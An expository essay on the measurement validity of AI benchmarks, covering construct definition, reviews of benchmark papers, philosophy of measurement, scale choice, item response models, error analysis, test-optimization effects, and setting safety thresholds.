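Evaluators often go straight from the background concept to the instrument without defining the ability they want to measure. Two teams may then argue about whether a score of 90% shows reasoning when they actually disagree about what reasoning is. If one team thinks it includes noticing when a problem can't be solved, adding more solvable problems to the test won't resolve the disagreement.

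This framework is most useful to people who are designing a test. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, also help people who already have a score and want to know what they can claim from it. They distinguish a construct from a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook. The evidence required grows with the distance between the score and the claim. Their main example is the multiple-choice science test GPQA:

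| Claim based on a GPQA score | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model answers questions of this kind accurately | The questions cover the subjects well, and the result holds in other settings where the claim should apply |
| The model answers other scientific questions accurately | Also, GPQA scores predict accuracy on those questions |
| The model diagnoses patients accurately | Also, GPQA scores predict diagnostic accuracy, or a tested theory connects scientific reasoning with medical reasoning |
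| The model has a general ability to reason | Also, convergent and discriminant evidence, and evidence that the test covers the parts of reasoning |

Salaudeen and colleagues find that the original GPQA paper gives reasonable support for the first claim, since experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts. The paper did not test whether scores predict later performance, and it left open whether the questions measure reasoning or specialized knowledge. This analysis covered only the original paper, so later studies may have filled some of these gaps.

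Under the framework, a result that doesn't support a broad claim can still support a narrower one. A developer who can't show that a model "reasons well" may still have good evidence that it solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, which is enough for many customers. But the framework sets no minimum correlation for supporting a claim. Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings subjective, and recommend stricter standards where a mistake could do more harm.

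### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark makers deal with these questions. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini removed the clearly unsuitable ones, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

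Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. That leaves about 41% of all the papers with a widely accepted definition. Statistical tests or uncertainty estimates were used to compare models in 16.0% of the papers, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. About a third compared their benchmark with others meant to measure something similar, which is a first step towards convergent evidence.

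Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems:

| Recommendation | Application to GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Its makers did, but should also separate reading comprehension from logic |
| Measure only that | Let models answer with a formula, so that slips in arithmetic don't count |
| Choose representative items | The writers worked from varied examples, but reworded questions would help |
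| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some problems secret, and mark the files so that developers can exclude them from training |
| Use statistics to compare models | Its makers reported the variation across several runs |
| Analyze the errors | Its makers did not, though later researchers did |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explain how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

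They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but that people who use it to test logical reasoning should explain the connection more clearly. A 90% score would therefore support a claim about grade-school mathematics much better than a claim that the model reasons well.

The review's percentages describe papers, and a benchmark can be better or worse than the paper that introduced it. A sound test may be published without an argument for its validity, and other researchers may validate it years later. An unsound test may also be published with such an argument, because the 53.4% includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. A paper without error bars may still report correct scores, and anyone with the item-level data can add the error bars later.

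The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it counts a widely used benchmark the same as one that nobody adopted. Some of the judgments were also difficult, and when reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. To find out how many of the benchmarks are valid, researchers would have to test the benchmarks themselves. They could draw a random sample from the 445, run the same models on every benchmark in it, and check whether the scores correlate as each benchmark's definition implies.

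## What a theory of measurement would have to establish

Any table of benchmark results contains far more regularities than anyone could explain, and many of them are accidents of a single test run. Before evaluators can measure anything, they need a way to pick out the regularities worth explaining. Philosophers of science have proposed two ways of doing this that apply quite directly to tables of scores.

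### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, distinguish data from phenomena. Data are what scientists record, such as thermometer readings. Phenomena are the stable features of the world that scientists infer from data and try to explain. Lead melts at about 327°C, for example, but nobody observes this directly. A chemist who measures the same sample repeatedly gets a scatter of readings, perhaps none of them exactly 327. Their average is a good estimate of the melting point if the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at 327°C, but not why the fourth reading was 327.4, because that reading also depends on the thermometer and on how quickly the chemist noticed the melting.

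By this distinction, every cell in a response matrix is data. Whether a model got item 17 right may depend on the prompt, the token limit and the other requests the provider processed in the same batch. The average score only summarizes these data. The phenomenon behind it might be that the model solves arithmetic problems reliably, or that it has memorized the answers from one website.

Phenomena should also show up when scientists use different procedures. Physicists at one laboratory found evidence of weak neutral currents, a rare kind of particle interaction, in about 100 of 290,000 photographs, and physicists at another found it in the records of electronic detectors. Bogen and Woodward suspect an artifact when an effect appears in only one specialized body of data or changes greatly with the method of detection. The ranking of Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 in the cybersecurity audit fails this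 test because it reversed when the testers changed how they scored the answers.

*Making contact with observations* argues, against Bogen and Woodward, that theories do predict data once scientists add suitable assumptions, for instance about the instrument. This can be true of benchmarks too. An analyst who knew that Pythia began its answers with a line break, and that HELM discarded everything after a line break, could have predicted the blank answers. The line between data and phenomena is therefore less sharp than Bogen and Woodward suggest. But the objection also implies that a theory of benchmark scores has to cover the harness as well as the model.

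### Dennett's test

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than the raw data. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few errors, describing the bars and listing the errors takes far fewer. As the errors multiply, the list grows, until describing the bars makes the description no shorter.

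The same test works on a table of scores. For 100 models and 1,000 items, listing every result takes 100,000 bits. A shorter description might give each model an ability and each item a difficulty, predict each result from these, and list the exceptions. The 1,100 abilities and difficulties take about 11,000 bits at 10 bits each. If 10% of the predictions are wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 47,000 more, for a total of 58,000. This is well below 100,000, so the table contains a real pattern by Dennett's standard. If the results were coin tosses, this method would take about 111,000 bits, which is more than listing every result.

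However, suppose the models got 90% of the answers right. The description "every answer is right, with these exceptions" would then take only 47,000 bits, without including any abilities or difficulties. The description that includes them is longer, though still shorter than the raw table, so the abilities in it contribute nothing. Ladyman and Ross ruled out such cases in 2007 by requiring, roughly, that a real pattern support predictions that no simpler pattern supports.

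McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that such tests can't separate real patterns from bogus ones. Anyone can describe any dataset as any pattern plus enough noise, and which pattern gives the shortest description depends on the noise. For example, abilities and difficulties might give the shortest description of a table from one harness. If a second harness has a serious formatting bug, the shortest description of its table might instead list which models trigger the bug, even though the models' abilities would be no less real. McAllister concludes that every pattern is real, because something in the world must have caused it.

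This is a strong objection to using compression as a test of what exists, but a weaker one to measurement. Model A's 90% on ShopMath had a cause, and people wanted to know whether it was reasoning or memory. McAllister accepts that checking a pattern on new data helps show how far a claim extends, which is what an evaluator needs to know. Evaluators can also choose how much noise to tolerate for a given purpose, as long as they state their choice.

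### A model, or a model with tools and a budget

Suppose that with $1 to spend on each task, Model X solves 40% of a set of tasks and Model Y solves 50%. With $10, X solves 70% and Y solves 60%. Neither model is better at both budgets, and a single score for each would hide this. An evaluator has to decide whether the score describes a model at one budget, a model with a particular scaffold, or how a model's success rate changes with spending.

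What to measure depends on the claim. A customer pays for the whole package, while a researcher comparing training methods wants to isolate the model's contribution. A regulator worried about misuse needs to know what a determined person could achieve with the best available tools. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, also distinguish a model's performance as released from its potential, which they measure after giving every model the same extra training for the benchmark.

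It can also be unclear what counts as an item. The Stanford AIMS Lab treats this as an open problem for agents, which act over many steps in changing environments. If an agent books a trip in 40 steps, the whole trip could count as one item, or each step could. Counting each step would make the score look far more precise than it is, because one early mistake can spoil all the later steps.

### What kind of scale a score lies on

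In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the comparisons they support. On an *ordinal* scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order has meaning. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences also mean equal amounts, so averages make sense. It isn't obvious which kind of scale benchmark scores belong to, and the answer can decide which model comes out ahead. Here are two new models, A and B, on two benchmarks:

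| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, percent correct | 97 | 20 | 58.5 |
| Model B, percent correct | 90 | 28 | 59.0 |
| Model A, log-odds | 3.48 | −1.39 | 1.04 |
| Model B, log-odds | 2.20 | −0.94 | 0.63 |

The log-odds of a score *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Converting percentages to log-odds never changes the order of models on one benchmark, but here it reverses the order of their averages. A leads by 7 percentage points on the first benchmark and B leads by 8 on the second, so B has the higher average. In log-odds, those leads are 1.28 and 0.44, so A has the higher average.

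Suppose model A scores 97% on one benchmark and 20% on another, while model B scores 90% and 28%. If the question is how many items each model solves, percentages are the right scale, and a customer with equal numbers of both kinds of task would get slightly more correct answers from B. If the percentages are meant to represent an ability, they don't show whether going from 90% to 97% takes more of it than going from 20% to 28%. If the scores are only ordinal, neither average is meaningful, and we can safely conclude only that each model leads on one benchmark.

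Item response models offer a way to justify a unit of ability. In the simplest one, the *Rasch model*, every item has the same discrimination, and the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. Difficulty cancels out when two AI models are compared on the same item, so the gap in their log-odds should be the same on easy and hard items. One unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every item. Researchers can test this by measuring the gap on separate groups of items. The two-parameter model, which lets discrimination vary, often fits better, but the gap then varies with an item's discrimination. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the choice between such models as a choice about what analysts are willing to assume.

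The results for models A and B fail the test. The gap between them is +1.28 on one benchmark and −0.44 on the other. A difference in discrimination between the benchmarks could change the size of the gap but not its direction. Unless the reversal is due to chance, the two benchmarks therefore don't measure a single shared ability. In that case, averaging log-odds is no better justified than averaging percentages, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each benchmark.

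Even when the Rasch model fits perfectly, it seems to assume its unit of ability rather than establish it. If *T* = e<sup>ability</sup> and *D* = e<sup>difficulty</sup>, the chance of success becomes *T* / (*T* + *D*), and the prediction for every item stays the same. But AI models with *T* = 1, 2 and 4 are equally far apart on the ability scale and not on the *T* scale, and no test result can show which scale is right. People could also record the logarithms of lengths, but laying two rods end to end gives a physical meaning to adding lengths, and nobody knows a comparable way to combine two abilities. This problem affects only claims about the size of differences in ability, not claims about order or predicted scores.

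A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has a limited meaning. By Epoch's figures, one point multiplies a model's odds of success by about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.24 on ARC-AGI. The claim that AI gained as much from 130 to 140 as from 140 to 150 relies on the index's formula. Ho and colleagues chose a single capability number mainly for simplicity.

METR's time horizon uses a unit from outside the test, the time a task takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) calls this "capability anchoring" and lists conditions for it, including that human time predicts how difficult the tasks are for AI. If it doesn't, a horizon in hours doesn't show how difficult a task AI can do. Even if it does, going from one hour to two need not be the same improvement as going from ten to twenty.

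### Error, and whether the test is the same for everyone

Metrology, the science of measurement, provides methods for combining many sources of random and systematic error, as Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, point out. Suppose the choice of items contributes a standard error of 1.8 points to a score, the wording of the prompt 2.0 and the judge model 1.5. If these are independent, the total is

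√(1.8² + 2.0² + 1.5²) = 3.1 points,

so an interval based only on the items would be little more than half as wide as it should be. A judge that always adds two points needs a correction instead.

Comparing models also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test works the same way for each model. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias scores across languages, criticizes earlier studies for not reporting how large a difference their procedure produces when the language stays the same. Without that baseline, readers can't tell a real difference between languages from noise.

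Psychologists look for items that favor one group by comparing test-takers of equal ability. Suppose that among models scoring about 70% overall, 80% of one company's models solve an item and only 40% of another's do. The item may have leaked to the first company. But if the whole benchmark leaked, the first company's total scores would rise too, and no single item would stand out. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) faces a similar problem because a language can affect a model's results on the whole test, so it checks whether the items keep the same order of difficulty in every language.

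Changes over time can distort a scale even if every individual test looks sound. Suppose the only link between an old benchmark and a new one is a model from 2025 that took both. If the old benchmark leaked into that model's training data and raised its score from 50% to 73%, the model's ability will be overestimated by one log-odds unit. The new benchmark will then look one unit too hard, and every later model's ability will also be overestimated by one unit. Using many linking models helps only if most of them had no such leak.

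### How thermometry escaped the circle

Validating a thermometer requires comparing its readings with the true temperature, which nobody knew before there were reliable thermometers. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, a scientist needed to plot its volume against temperature, and the temperatures would have had to come from a thermometer. Evaluators have the same problem when they check a reasoning benchmark against other reasoning benchmarks.

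The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists got past this problem with temperature in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Once thermometers roughly agreed with sensations of heat, scientists could use the instruments to correct the sensations. They looked for events that always happened at the same reading, such as boiling, and had to define even those more carefully. In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, which let him avoid assumptions about how substances expand. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. The mercury thermometers therefore couldn't all be right, though agreement among the air thermometers didn't prove them right. Thermodynamics later gave temperature a definition that didn't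 depend on any particular substance.

The philosopher Eran Tal emphasizes that calibration relies on models of the instruments. Scientists work out how the quantity being measured and any disturbances affect each instrument, correct the readings, and check whether the corrected readings agree within their stated uncertainty. In AI evaluation, this would mean correcting scores for known effects of the harness or answer format before comparing benchmarks.

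Evaluators could copy Regnault's method by giving five teams the same written definition of arithmetic reasoning and having each build a test independently. If the five tests place the same models very differently, the definition doesn't pick out one quantity. Archived open-weight models could serve as fixed points, since their parameters never change. If an archived model's score shifts after a software update, the harness caused the shift. Old models make poor fixed points for the hardest new tests, though, because they would score close to zero.

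Regular laws relating ability to other quantities would also help. Stanford AIMS Lab cites work in which ability, estimated with item response models, rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The simplicity of this relationship is some reason to prefer that ability scale, which partly answers the objection that its unit is arbitrary. The relationship doesn't show that the ability is reasoning, because more training compute improves performance on almost everything.

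### When developers optimize for the test

Developers change their models in response to benchmarks, whereas publishing the melting point of lead doesn't change the temperature at which it melts. Most measurement theory makes no allowance for such responses, so Goodhart's law is a problem for the theory as well as for the people who run the tests.

*Design*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, traces the problem to the gap between an ability and the tasks used to test it. Mathematical reasoning covers many kinds of problems, so a developer can train a model on the kind a benchmark tests without improving it on the others. The chapter's example is an index of AI companies' transparency. Scores jumped after the first edition, and the chapter attributes this to companies learning which disclosures counted.

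The chapter describes several ways the gap can mislead. Even if nobody tries to exploit it, choosing the top scorer partly selects for luck. If 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences, a model that scores 20 points above average is typically only about 0.7 × 20 = 14 points better than average. A relation that holds for ordinary models may not hold for one built to maximize the score. Safety and safety-test scores may also rise together because careful training improves both, in which case training for the test improves only the score.

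Keeping the items secret only partly helps. Under the Ladder method, the evaluator publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin, so developers learn little about the hidden items from repeated submissions. But they can still train on the same kind of task. The chapter therefore recommends publishing the definition of the ability and some sample tasks, while hiding both the real items and the process that generates them. This should make the score harder to inflate, but outsiders can't check whether the hidden tasks fit the definition. Replacing the items regularly also makes scores from different years harder to compare unless some items carry over.

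*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a benchmark's validity as declining with use. If so, evidence of validity should include the date it was collected. Evaluators could write a small set of new items every few months and stop relying on the old ones when the gap between scores on the old and new items grows.

### When a ranking is enough

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because absolute scores don't carry over from one dataset to another. Hardt also argues that benchmarks need a firmer scientific basis, since researchers never worked out the underlying methods and avoided the consequences mostly by luck.

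The best evidence that model rankings hold on new data comes from image recognition, where rebuilding ImageNet's test set lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points but hardly changed the order of the models. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main designs from the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The size of each design's improvement over earlier ones also correlated strongly between the two datasets.

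Hardt accepts that this stability has weakened for language models. In the ImageNot experiment, every design was trained on the same data, whereas language models are trained on different and often secret data, and some have been trained more on the kind of task being tested. In the study of extra training, Zhang and colleagues compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 models. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after each was given the same training for the benchmark. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of pairs before the training and 88% after it.

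The experiment is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. But it included no model with more than 14 billion parameters, and most of its benchmarks were multiple-choice. Outsiders usually can't give a company's closed model the same training, and a customer who plans to use a model as released also needs to know how it performs without that training.

Even someone who wants only a ranking faces a further problem when combining several benchmarks. If models are ranked by the sum of their places, the order of two models can depend on which others are included. Suppose A beats B on mathematics and coding, and B beats A on translation. A's places add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B's to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A wins. Suppose two weak models are then included, which come last on mathematics and coding but fall between B and A on translation. A's total becomes 1 + 1 + 4 = 6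 and B's stays at 5, so B wins. Adding scores instead of places avoids this, but then the choice of scale matters again.

Many specialists in measurement want more than a stable ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that even comparing two systems requires evidence that the test measures what it should. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that benchmarks should specify which real-world quantity their scores represent. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, reconciles the two sides by distinguishing two uses of benchmarks. A benchmark works as a compass if it shows which of two models is better, and as a certificate if it shows that a model is good enough. Koyejo adds that using a benchmark as a compass also requires evidence, since training for the test can change the ranking.

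This distinction settles much of the disagreement. A developer who wants to know whether the latest version improved needs only an ordering, and so does a customer choosing between two models that cost the same. If one model costs twice as much, the customer also needs to know how much more work it will do. Showing that progress is speeding up requires a scale with equal units. An insurer who wants to let a model decide claims alone needs to know its actual error rate on such claims, because even the top-ranked model may make too many mistakes.

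Safety thresholds place the greatest demands on measurement because they depend on a model's absolute score. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its new model completes 55%. If a different harness lowers every model's score by 12 points, the ranking stays the same, but the new model scores 43% and avoids the safeguards. The company therefore has to specify the test setup in advance, including the tools and budget that a determined attacker would have. It should also allow for error. If the standard error is 3 points, a cautious rule would apply the safeguards to any model that scores about 45% or higher, because a model whose true rate is 50% would score below that only about 5% of the time.

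None of this shows that 50% is the right threshold. Schwartz and colleagues note that benchmarks inform minimum standards but rarely define what is adequate for a given policy. To justify that threshold, the company would need evidence of how much harm people could do with a model that scores 50%, for example from supervised trials with harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.
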